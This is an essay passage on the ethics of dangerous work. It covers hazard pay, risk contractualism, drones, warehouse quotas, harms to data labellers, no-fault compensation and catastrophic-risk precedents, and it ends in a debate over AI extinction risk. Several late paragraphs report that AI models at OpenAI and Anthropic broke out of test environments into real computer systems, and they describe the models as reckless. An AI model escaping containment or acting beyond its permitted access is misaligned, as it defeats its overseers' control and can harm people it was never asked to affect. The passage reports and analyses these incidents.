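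Economists use these premiums to estimate the value of preventing one expected death in a large group when nobody knows in advance who will die. They call this the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that year. Together they receive $10 million, and the extra risk kills one of them on average, so the estimated value of a statistical life is $10 million.

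value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

The $10 million is the rate at which the workers trade money for small risks, and it doesn't imply that any of them would accept certain death for that sum. The employer should buy a machine guard that removes the danger for $6 million a year and save the premiums. If the guard costs $15 million, the theory implies that the workers would rather have the money.

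Governments use such estimates to decide how much businesses should spend on preventing deaths, including deaths from pollution. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a value on the lives saved by limits on fine particles and ozone, but still counted the limits' cost to companies. In *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed a newspaper report of the change. He was less troubled by the change than by the reporter's assumption that dangerous jobs pay more because they are dangerous.

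According to *Hazard Pay in Unsafe Jobs*, dangerous jobs pay more only if workers know about the hazard, dislike it and have more than one job to choose from. Dorman and Boden doubt that many workplaces meet these conditions. They point out that American nursing assistants have more than twice the average injury rate and typically earn barely enough to keep a family of four out of poverty. But the right comparison is with safer jobs the same people could get, so this example doesn't refute the theory. Most studies that try to make that comparison, by adjusting for factors such as education and experience, do find a premium for dangerous work.

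Dorman and Boden have more damaging objections to the studies. Researchers usually assign each worker the average rate of fatal accidents for her industry and occupation, so they cannot see whether the most dangerous employers in an industry also pay the least. They also leave out disease, which kills between five and 13 times as many American workers as injuries do. If including disease raised the extra risk in the example to 10 in 10,000, the same $1,000 would put the value of a statistical life at $1 million. If disease were concentrated in jobs with few accidents, some jobs that the studies count as safe would be the most dangerous.

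High wages in a dangerous industry can also have other causes, such as large profits or a strong union. Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, adjusted for differences between industries in American data from 1982. Only union members still seemed to receive extra pay for danger, and non-union workers in dangerous jobs probably earned less than similar workers in safe ones.

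Other errors hide premiums that do exist. More capable workers tend to get both better pay and safer jobs, so safety can appear to raise wages. Bender and Mridha, in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, found that premiums are lower where unemployment is high, and that studies covering many places underestimate the premiums if they ignore local unemployment.

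When readers of Gelman's post cited newer research, including a study of Alaskan fishing crews, Dorman replied that the study had not properly separated the danger of fishing in bad weather from the unpleasantness. But he would not be surprised if these crews did earn extra for the risk, since the dangers are vivid and capable workers are scarce. Hazard pay is probably real for workers like these, and small or missing for workers who don't know the danger or can't leave their jobs. If so, workers in general have not agreed to risk their lives at any single price, and those with the least choice about danger are also the least likely to be paid extra for it.

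### Hughes's objection to paying for danger

Several writers on business ethics hold that consent must come with fair hazard pay, safety measures or both. Hughes thinks a job can meet these conditions and still be wrong to offer. He imagines a couple at a mountain cabin who realise during a storm that they have forgotten the truffles for dinner. They offer a courier 50 per cent more than the usual fee to drive up the dangerous road, and the courier, who has plenty of safer work, agrees. In a second case, a clinic on the mountain runs out of medical supplies and pays a courier the same premium for the same drive. Hughes thinks it is permissible for the clinic to make its offer but not for the couple to make theirs.

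Hughes bases this on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm intended as an end or a means is harder to justify than one that is only a foreseen side effect. He defends the doctrine with Kant's principle that nobody should use a person merely as a means, which Hughes takes to rule out treating people in ways they could not rationally accept. He argues that anyone with plans for the future needs to stay alive and able to act, and so cannot rationally agree to death as a means to somebody's ends.

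Hughes then extends the doctrine from harm to risk. A factory that pollutes a river may be at fault, but its plans would work just as well if the pollution endangered nobody. A researcher who puts a toxin in the water supply to see how many people fall ill needs them to be at risk. Hughes argues that the truffle courier resembles the researcher, because his only reason to prefer the mountain road is the premium he earns by facing danger. The clinic's courier might be driving for the patients' sake and insist on the premium only as fair terms, just as a man might refuse to go camping without morning coffee even though coffee isn't his reason for going.

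Two standards for employers follow. The first is that an employer should not offer a dangerous job if extra pay is the only sensible reason to choose it over safer work, unless workers need the money for something very important. If the job could kill them, they must need the money to keep themselves or someone else alive. If it could only injure them, paying for a sick child's treatment would be enough, but sending the child to college would not. Hughes's example is a mine for gems that people buy purely for status. If its owners can't make it safe, and the miners could live on similar work elsewhere, the owners should not run it. Logging and fishing can continue because society needs them, and a worker can reasonably value meeting that need.

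By the second standard, employers may not pay workers more as a substitute for protecting them. American tree-care companies hire contract climbers, at a premium, for climbs that their regular staff refuse. Someone might reasonably love climbing trees, but regular climbers use the same skills in greater safety, so only the money can explain taking the more dangerous version. Hughes lets an employer omit a safety measure because of its cost in only three situations:

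- workers need the hazard pay to meet basic needs, or to survive if the risk is of death;
- the measure adds so little safety that workers would not ask for more pay to go without it; or
- the cost would put a socially necessary industry out of business.

The employer with the $15 million machine guard would therefore usually have to buy it, even if every worker preferred the cash.

The weakest step is the claim that the courier intends the risk. If the storm cleared after he had agreed the price, he and the couple would both be delighted. That suggests he is aiming at the delivery and the money, and the danger is only an obstacle. Hughes can reply that without the danger there would have been no premium, so the danger is part of what the two sides agreed to exchange. Bailey (2020), in *Dangerous Work, Intention, and the Ethics of Hazard Pay*, also questions whether workers intend such risks,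 but ends up supporting Hughes by developing an account of what counts as a means that makes the claim plausible. Any such account has to explain how the courier can intend a danger he hopes to avoid, without implying that workers intend every drawback that raises their wages.

The first standard depends heavily on this step and has some harsh results. Under it, an employer should not offer risky work to a mother who wants it to pay for her daughter's degree. Hughes does not say that the law should forbid such offers, but Zwolinski could still ask how the mother gains from losing the choice.

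The case for the second standard is stronger because it also has support that doesn't depend on intention. People who face a danger every day tend to put it out of their minds, as Dorman and Boden note, while the employer controls the workplace and often knows more about it. One of Gelman's readers quoted a news report about workshops that cut artificial stone, whose dust destroys the lungs. Safety officials visited more than a hundred of them over six months and saw no worker with adequate breathing protection during the most dangerous tasks. It is hard to believe that all of these workers had weighed the risk and preferred the money a mask would cost to the protection it would give.

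### The trapped miner

Even a careful employer has to decide which dangers to spend money on. Suppose a mining company can afford only one of two projects. It can dig out a trapped miner who will otherwise die, or it can install roof supports that remove a 3-in-1,000 risk of death for each of its 1,000 other miners. The trapped miner is an identified victim, while the three miners expected to die without the supports are statistical victims, because nobody knows who they are. The supports would prevent three expected deaths and the rescue would prevent one, yet many people would choose the rescue.

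Contractualists, who think that a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects, try to explain this without adding up deaths. They look for the strongest individual complaint instead. But they disagree about whether to measure a complaint by a person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by the loss to whoever is actually harmed (*ex post*).

Frick (2015) defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and social risk*. On this approach, the trapped miner has a far stronger complaint because he is certain to die without rescue, while each of the others faces only an added 3-in-1,000 risk of death. The company should therefore rescue him. On the ex post approach, the company should also consider the miners who will die if it doesn't install the supports. If the deaths are independent, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one miner will die, and his death will be as bad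 as the trapped man's even though the company can't identify him today.

The ex ante answer can change with what people know. If a survey showed which three miners the roof would crush, each of them would have as strong a claim as the trapped man, even though the same three would have died without the survey. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, considers it a problem for the ex ante view that knowing who would die can matter in this way. The answer also depends on when someone asks. Before the accident, all 1,001 miners would have chosen the supports over a fund to rescue one of them, because the supports would cut each miner's risk by 3 in 1,000 and the fund by about 1 in 1,000. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists should judge risks ex post.

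That approach counts only the largest individual loss, so it would forbid even ordinary projects such as building bridges. A country that builds enough bridges will eventually lose a builder, and no commuter gains anything as important as a life from a shorter journey. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many principles contractualists propose in effect add up different people's gains and losses, and that the rest would forbid all action if people applied them to everyday risks. The ex ante view permits the bridges, provided each builder's small risk is reasonable given what he and others gain.

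Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm that occurs and the risk people have to live under. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, thinks the ex ante view explains many common judgements about prevention but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. A mining company rarely has to resolve this question before acting because, as *The Ethical Obligation to Save Trapped Miners* (2010) points out, the money for a rescue does not normally come out of next year's safety budget. The company should usually have installed the supports already, and it should also rescue the trapped miner.

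The dispute matters more after someone has died. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of acceptable risks should receive compensation, because someone who loses from a bargain that was fair to everyone beforehand seems to have no complaint. But the worker who died was paid the same $1,000 premium as the 9,999 who survived, and it is hard to believe that her family has no further claim. In practice, such claims often go unmet. Dorman and Boden report that only half to three-quarters of injured American workers eligible for cash benefits receive them, and that the benefits replace less than a fifth of their lost wages.

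These arguments suggest six tests for whether a dangerous job is permissible. Passing one does not always make up for failing another, and high pay is a particularly poor substitute for precautions.

- Consent: do workers know how large the risk is, including the risk of slow diseases, and have they agreed to it?
- Alternatives: could they refuse the job and still make a decent living?
- Pay: do they earn enough more than they would in safer work to make the bargain fair?
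- Precautions: has the employer taken the safety measures it can afford, even if workers would accept money to go without them?
- Purpose: does the work meet a need, or offer something else of value, that makes it worth doing for reasons besides the wage?
- Compensation afterwards: will the employer or the state support injured workers and the families of the dead, even if the risk was a reasonable one to take?

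## How algorithmic decisions compare with dangerous work

When a mining company sends a machine underground instead of a person, it no longer has to ask whether a worker consented to the danger or was paid enough to face it. Many people hope AI will end dangerous work in this way. But employers also use algorithms to set the pace of work, and that pace can injure workers. Algorithms can also harm people who never took a dangerous job, such as benefit claimants.

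### Machines that take over the danger

In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armies must use drones where these can replace pilots. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes the rule he relied on, which Strawser calls the principle of unnecessary risk. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal should not expose her to a potentially lethal risk if a safer means would work as well.
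2. This duty lapses if the safer means would be unjust or would make the world worse.
3. In a justified military operation, a drone can often do a crewed aircraft's job without either drawback.
4. So the commander should use the drone.

1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) compares this with using a bomb-disposal robot. If the robot can defuse a bomb as well as a police officer can, her chief should not send her. This principle has no exception for consent or pay, so it would still apply if she had volunteered in return for a bonus. It is less clear how much the chief must spend on the robot, because the principle applies only "other things being equal".

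In war, other things may not be equal. The peace scholar David Cortright has no objection to keeping soldiers safe, but in *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012) he worries that weapons with so little risk will weaken restraints on using force. McMahan explains in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* (2012) that such weapons appeal to democratic leaders whose voters would not accept casualties. If a drone kills half as many civilians per strike as a crewed aircraft, but leaders order three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. Strawser could reply that his principle covers only justified strikes. That reply would defend the principle, but a government deciding whether to buy drones still has to predict how it will use them.

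Another objection is that soldiers ought to accept some danger to spare civilians, as the philosopher Michael Walzer argues. Olsthoorn answers that a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and give its operators a better view. If a drone does protect civilians better, sending a pilot instead would put both the pilot and civilians at greater risk only to show that soldiers are brave.

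Following the principle also doesn't always require delegating the decision. A pilot who controls a drone from another continent is out of physical danger but still decides whether to fire. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) uses Strawser's principle to defend weapons that select their own targets, but Strawser himself told UConn Today that a morally responsible human has to be involved. Simpson and Müller disagree with him in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015). They think the crucial question is whether such weapons redistribute risk fairly, and that some would.

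Sewer cleaning in India is a much easier case. Gas kills people who climb into sewers and septic tanks, and a remotely operated machine can do the job without making decisions about people. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) reports that adoption is still patchy because towns lack money and trained operators rather than the technology. A government programme has registered tens of thousands of these workers, but there is no independently verified public count of those who have retrained as robot operators. That number matters because a cleaner who loses a deadly job and can't find another may not feel helped by the machine.

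Some workers also value jobs that outsiders would abolish. Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, accept that robots should clear mines and toxic waste, but argue that many "dirty" or "dull" jobs are bad mainly because of low pay, poor equipment and lack of control. They describe a Japanese nursing home that tried a robot for lifting residents. It might have saved the staff from serious back injuries, but they put it in a closet within days. Residents found it uncomfortable, and the carers thought that caring with their own hands was the most important part of the job.

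This is a good reason to ask workers before automating their jobs, though a weaker one when the danger is grave. A carer may reasonably prefer some back pain to handing residents over to a machine, but it is harder to think of a benefit of entering a gas-filled sewer that would justify the risk of death.

### Whether AI reaches the most dangerous jobs

Engineers often justify robots by saying the machines will do "dull, dirty and dangerous" work. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 919 robotics publications from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase. Only 2.7 per cent defined any of the three words, and 8.7 per cent named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. Finding the most dangerous jobs takes some research, because official databases miss up to 70 per cent of injuries at work by some estimates.

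Refuse collection shows that engineers who consider only a job's danger can remove parts of it that workers like. American collectors suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national rate. A truck with a mechanical arm spares them the lifting, but it needs only one driver, who works the arm with a joystick. Nakajima and colleagues point out that this takes away the varied tasks and the company of a crew, which are among the things collectors like about the job. A city might still be right to buy the truck, but it could keep drivers in teams or rotate their duties.

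Other kinds of AI may not reach dangerous jobs. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) compared working conditions in 754 American occupations with two measures of AI exposure, meaning how much AI could affect the work. One measure is based on whether a language model could speed up an occupation's tasks, and the other on how well AI's capabilities match the abilities the occupation requires. Yu scored working conditions by combining 21 ratings of hazards, unpleasant surroundings, repetition and lack of discretion.

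More exposed occupations had better conditions. Within broad job families, occupations one standard deviation higher on the language-model measure of exposure scored 0.35 standard deviations lower on bad conditions. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations on the abilities measure. Hazard ratings alone showed the same pattern.

The result weakens considerably after adjustment. In the 736 occupations with complete data, the language-model figure fell from 0.34 to 0.09 once Yu adjusted for how much climbing, kneeling, bending and standing each job involves. Adding wages and required training left it at about 0.10, with a 95 per cent confidence range that included zero. The fully adjusted figure for the abilities measure was 0.19, and its range excluded zero. Among jobs with similar physical demands and pay, then, those with worse conditions are only slightly less exposed to AI, if at all.

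The adjustment shows that the pattern is largely a difference between desk work and physical work. Still, about 41 million jobs, nearly a third of those in the study, score above the median for bad conditions and at or below the median on both measures of exposure. Construction labourers, whose work is both strenuous and hazardous, are in this group, as are heavy truck drivers and nursing assistants. But the measures describe technical potential rather than what employers use, and they don't cover robotics as a whole. Driverless trucks, for example, could remove both the risks drivers face and the wages they earn, even if the occupation scores low on exposure.

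### Warehouse quotas and injuries

Algorithms already affect many physical jobs by managing the people who do them. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes warehouses where software routinely calculates each person's speed and managers judge workers mainly by such figures. Amazon's warehouses are the most closely studied.

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses that use robots with traditional ones. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), the robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries that keep people off work, such as broken bones, but 77 per cent more injuries that do not, such as sprains and strains. Robots took over the heavy lifting and long walks. In online posts, workers at these sites described the job as less exhausting but more repetitive, and some reported targets two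 to three times as high as at traditional sites.

Whether robots reduce injuries overall depends on how common each kind was to begin with. If a traditional warehouse has *S* severe injuries and *N* milder ones, the change at a robotic warehouse is:

change in injuries = 0.77*N* − 0.40*S*

The total number of injuries falls only if severe injuries were nearly twice as common as milder ones. Even if the total rises, workers might be better off, because a broken back is much worse than a sprained wrist. But a strain that never heals can end someone's working life without being counted as severe.

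This may help explain why other comparisons disagree. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's figures, in which the rate of serious injury in 2019 was 54 per cent higher in robotic warehouses. Unions usually count an injury as serious if the worker has to move to lighter duties, but Burtch and his colleagues would class many such injuries as non-severe. Amazon reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of injuries needing more than first aid and of injuries that led to lost working time.

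None of these comparisons isolates the effect of quotas. An internal Amazon study called Project Soteria came closer. During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed speed targets and gave them more time off. The study found that each policy lowered the risk of injury and recommended keeping both, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Managers refused, partly because productivity might suffer. A second internal study found that workers who tried to keep up with quotas usually exceeded the number of repetitions beyond which injuries increased, according to CBS News' *Amazon brushed off internal warnings about worker injuries, Senate probe finds*.

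*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”*, a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, made these studies public in December 2024. According to its calculations, Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and in each of the past seven years Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be hurt as those at other companies' warehouses. The first figure is lower partly because the industry average includes Amazon.

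Amazon calls the report selective and outdated. It says its own economists found Project Soteria's methods flawed, and that a trial of extra breaks based on the second study didn't work. It prefers to compare its warehouses with those of other employers that have more than 1,000 staff. Fortune (2023) reported that regulators in Washington state had linked Amazon's monitoring and discipline to muscle and joint injuries. After six weeks of testimony, a judge found that the regulators had not proved the pace of work hazardous and threw out their citations. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal.

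Amazon also points out that between 2019 and 2023 its deliveries got faster while its overall injury rate fell by 28 per cent and its rate of injuries that led to time off work fell by 75 per cent. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that quotas are harmless. Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, so delivery speed doesn't indicate how fast its workers were moving.

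High quotas probably do injure some workers, since two internal studies suggested this and repeated strain is a plausible cause. Nobody outside Amazon has the data to say how many. The same software could also protect workers, because an employer that can count every movement can cap the number as easily as it can set a quota. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which has reduced the forces on their lower backs by an average of 5 per cent.

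### Content moderators and data labellers

Physical distance from danger doesn't always prevent injury. Olsthoorn notes that drone pilots can develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and so can people who view violent material on a screen all day. Content moderators remove such material from social media, often after software has flagged it. Data labellers sort the examples that AI systems learn from. Nakajima and colleagues class both jobs as work that automation depends on and that is hidden from customers.

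In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 10,000 people. Each was to receive at least $1,000, and more if they had a diagnosis. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed to provide more counselling, and tools that mute sound and show videos in black and white.

*The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor, Samasource. He made the diagnoses for a lawsuit, and most of the cases were severe. Meta, which owns Facebook, would not comment on the lawsuit but said it required contractors to provide counselling and pay above local industry rates. The diagnoses are strong evidence that these people were ill, but they don't establish how common PTSD is among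 moderators, because everyone diagnosed was involved in the lawsuit and there was no comparison group.

Samasource, by then called Sama, also labelled text for OpenAI. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax for reading passages that included descriptions of child sexual abuse and torture. All four workers it interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. They described targets of 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift and said pressure to work made counselling hard to get. Sama said the target was 70 passages, pay could reach $3.74 an hour, and counselling was available at any time. OpenAI said it took the mental health of its contractors' workers seriously and had understood that these workers could refuse explicit material without penalty.

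OpenAI wanted the labels for a filter that would keep such text away from ChatGPT's users. A good filter could also spare later moderators from reading it, so exposing a few people might prevent much harm. Under the principle of unnecessary risk, this would be acceptable only if OpenAI could not have trained the filter with less exposure. Shorter shifts and fewer passages per person would have been obvious precautions and, at these wages, would not have cost much.

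### A miner, a pedestrian and a benefit claimant

The tests for dangerous work apply directly to warehouse workers and labellers because they have an employer and a wage. The tests fit less well when an algorithm endangers somebody who doesn't work for the organisation using it.

| Test | Miner | Pedestrian near a driverless car | Benefit claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Accepted the job, perhaps without knowing every danger | Nobody asked | Applied for the benefit, not for the program |
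| Alternatives | Other jobs, if the region has any | Cannot avoid streets | Often no other way to pay the rent |
| Pay | A wage and sometimes a premium | None | None, since she was already entitled to the benefit |
| Precautions | Roof supports, ventilation | Road tests, sensors, limits on where the car drives | Error checks, a warning before suspension, a fast appeal |
| Purpose | Materials that people need | Transport, perhaps with fewer crashes | Fewer overpayments, cheaper or faster decisions |
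| Compensation | Insurance that pays without proof of fault | Insurance or a lawsuit | The missing payments, if she wins an appeal |

The comparison is strongest for precautions. The mining company, the car company and the agency all control the danger and know more about it than the person exposed to it. An agency that skips a test because it costs money acts much like a mine owner who skips the roof supports. But testing is a much older habit in engineering. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, counted 529 entries on the list of standards that supported the EU's law on machine safety, but found only a few standardised requirements for AI in hiring and managing staff.

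The comparison fails most clearly on consent. The claimant's signature on the application form does little to excuse the agency, because she would have lost her home if she hadn't signed, and the form is unlikely to have told her the program's error rate. Some miners are in nearly the same position, such as those in Appalachia whose region had no other employers. Their consent doesn't excuse much either, so comparing her with them does little to help the agency's case.

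Hazard pay fails for a different reason, which is that everyone receives the same amount while the losses fall on a few. Suppose a program wrongly suspends 1 per cent of an agency's 100,000 claimants each year, and each suspension costs the claimant $1,600 in late fees, loans and moving costs, even after she recovers the missing payments. The expected loss is $16 per claimant. The agency could add $16 a year to everyone's benefit, which would cost $1.6 million and match the total loss. But most of that money would go to the 99,000 claimants who were not wrongly suspended, and the other 1,000 would each get $16 towards a loss of $1,600.

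Even paying the claimant a generous premium would not give the agency a right to misjudge her. A miner hit by a falling roof is not being judged, but an agency that suspends a claimant's payments treats her as someone who may have cheated and withholds money she is legally owed. It owes her a correction and an explanation as well as money.

The agency has a better defence if the program makes fewer mistakes than its officials did, just as a mine owner who installs a safer lift doesn't owe the miners extra pay for using it. A driverless-car company can make the same defence. At Waymo's injury rate, driverless cars would cause more injuries than the human drivers they replaced only if they drove more than five times as many miles. The defence fails for anyone whose own risk went up, and it doesn't settle what the agency owes people it has harmed.

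### Compensation without proof of fault

Under workers' compensation, an injured worker receives medical care and part of her lost wages without having to prove that anybody was at fault. In return, she usually gives up the right to sue her employer. A similar scheme for algorithmic decisions would help most where there is a responsibility gap, because claimants could be compensated without identifying who was at fault.

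Britain already has something close to this for the pedestrian. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to pay the victim, and nobody has to explain the car's software in court first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

A scheme for benefit claimants would have to define the injury more carefully. The claimant would still need to show that the suspension was wrong, but not that someone had been careless or that the program was biased. This is feasible for a housing benefit, because rules set out who is entitled to it. It is much harder for a job applicant, who may have been one of ten good candidates for a single post. A fund could pay her for a lost chance, but she would first have to show that the software misjudged her, and she usually can't find that out.

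The money should come from the organisation that uses the system, so that mistakes cost it something. In the benefits example, the agency's yearly bill would be:

wrong suspensions × share of victims who receive payment × loss per victim

If every victim were paid, compensation would total $1.6 million, and a repair that halved the errors would save $800,000. If only a tenth were paid, the same repair would save $80,000, and an agency that cared only about its budget might decide against it. Workers' compensation already has this weakness, since many injured Americans who qualify for cash benefits never receive them.

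An agency can find the victims of an algorithm more easily than an employer can find workers with a slowly developing disease, because the program applies the same rule to everyone and can keep a record of each case. Once one claimant proves that the rule is wrong, the agency can search its files for everyone else the rule affected and pay them without waiting for them to apply. Robodebt's victims would have been easy to identify this way because the fault was in the formula.

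Claimants should not have to give up their right to sue in exchange for compensation. Miners can refuse to work until the company repairs the roof, but people who depend on a benefit have no comparable way to put pressure on an agency. If they could only collect payments, the agency could treat their losses as a running cost and leave the program unchanged. A better scheme would compensate them quickly and still let them ask a court to stop the program.

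## Work that endangers people outside the workplace

Miners are paid and accept at least some of the danger of their work, unlike the people who live below the mine's waste dam. The law usually protects these residents by limiting the danger and making the company pay for any damage. This approach fails when the possible harm is an epidemic or everyone's death, because no company could pay for it. Scientists faced dangers of this kind at least three times before AI, and used a different rule each time.

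### Los Alamos and the atmosphere

In July 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen.

Teller and two others at Los Alamos set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy fusion would add with the energy the air would radiate away. Even when they assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone expected, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at temperatures no bomb then planned could reach, where losses were about 1.6 times the gains.

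A more famous rule comes from Arthur Compton, who led much of the early research on the bomb. According to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability, and the 1946 report doesn't contain one. The physicists had asked whether the reaction was possible and concluded that it wasn't.

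Whoever thought of it, the limit is less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. It also leaves out the chance that the calculation itself was wrong:

risk = chance of a serious mistake × chance of ignition if there is one

If those chances were one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the risk would be ten in a million, over three times the limit. American physicists made such a mistake in 1954, when they assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would hardly react. In the test, the bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force.

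### Recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogens

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone might give a common gut bacterium genes from a tumour virus. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide how the work could resume.

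They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them as the feared harms failed to appear. The method suits a danger that people can contain while they learn about it. AI companies also use containment, but it failed during the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

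Under the rules for pathogens, researchers no longer made the decision themselves. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a review by the health department. Reviewers had to find, among other things, that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work as well.

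President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025, one day before broader rules from 2024 were due to take effect. This pause covers federally funded research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and is meant to last at least until the White House replaces the 2024 rules. The White House missed its own September 2025 deadline for replacing them. Like the earlier rules, the pause works through federal funding, so it gives officials little control over companies that spend their own money, as the leading AI companies do.

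### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, spent most of three years at OpenAI and then about four months at Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood it but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

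Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually do so.

The resignation attracted far more attention once Evan Hubinger replied to it. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, which said Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another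 Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman report in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that when CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company referred it to a second post by Hubinger. In it, he said that present AI had little chance of gaining such power, and cited Anthropic's own risk report. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. On 13 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

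Coxon, Amodei and Altman agree more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon wrote that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress but said this did not mean halting it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also suggested slowing down, but on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

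### How much the researchers' fear proves

Coxon's lost shares make it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, and so do the posts from people who stayed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one in which Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving. These people probably mean what they say, and their sincerity is some evidence of danger because they know the technology well and work with models that outsiders have not seen.

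However sincere, Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and other researchers put the risk far lower. Agreement with him among employees of the same few companies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they read the same arguments and talk to one another, and people who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to want those jobs. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI found the pace of development terrifying but wrote that he didn't know how likely literal extinction was.

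Experts also disagree about how to interpret the summer's break-ins. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher quoted in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction*, sees them mainly as security failures, which people have decades of practice preventing, though he accepts that alignment looks much harder. Anthropic at first blamed its first three incidents mostly on operational mistakes, such as leaving test systems connected to the internet. After finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' recklessness. The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can do harm nobody asked for. Estimating a probability of extinction from them takes several more steps, which nobody can calculate the way Bethe calculated the heat loss from burning air.

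Even if Hubinger's estimate is far too high, the risk would still be unacceptable by Compton's standard. Ten per cent is about 33,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million. If the estimate were a thousand times too high, the true risk would be one in 10,000, still about 33 times the limit. Compton's figure concerns a bomb project and Hubinger's a decade of work by a whole industry, but that difference is too small to bring the risk under the limit.

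### The argument that a worried researcher should stop

A person's own beliefs affect what she may do, even if they turn out to be false. Someone who fires a gun at a stranger acts wrongly if she believes it is loaded, whether or not it is. Applied to an AI researcher, the argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody may help to impose a large risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, unless she has a very strong justification.
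2. A researcher who shares Hubinger's estimate believes that building ever more capable AI imposes such a risk on everyone.
3. By making AI models more capable, she helps to impose it.
4. She has no strong enough justification.
5. So, given what she believes, she may not continue.

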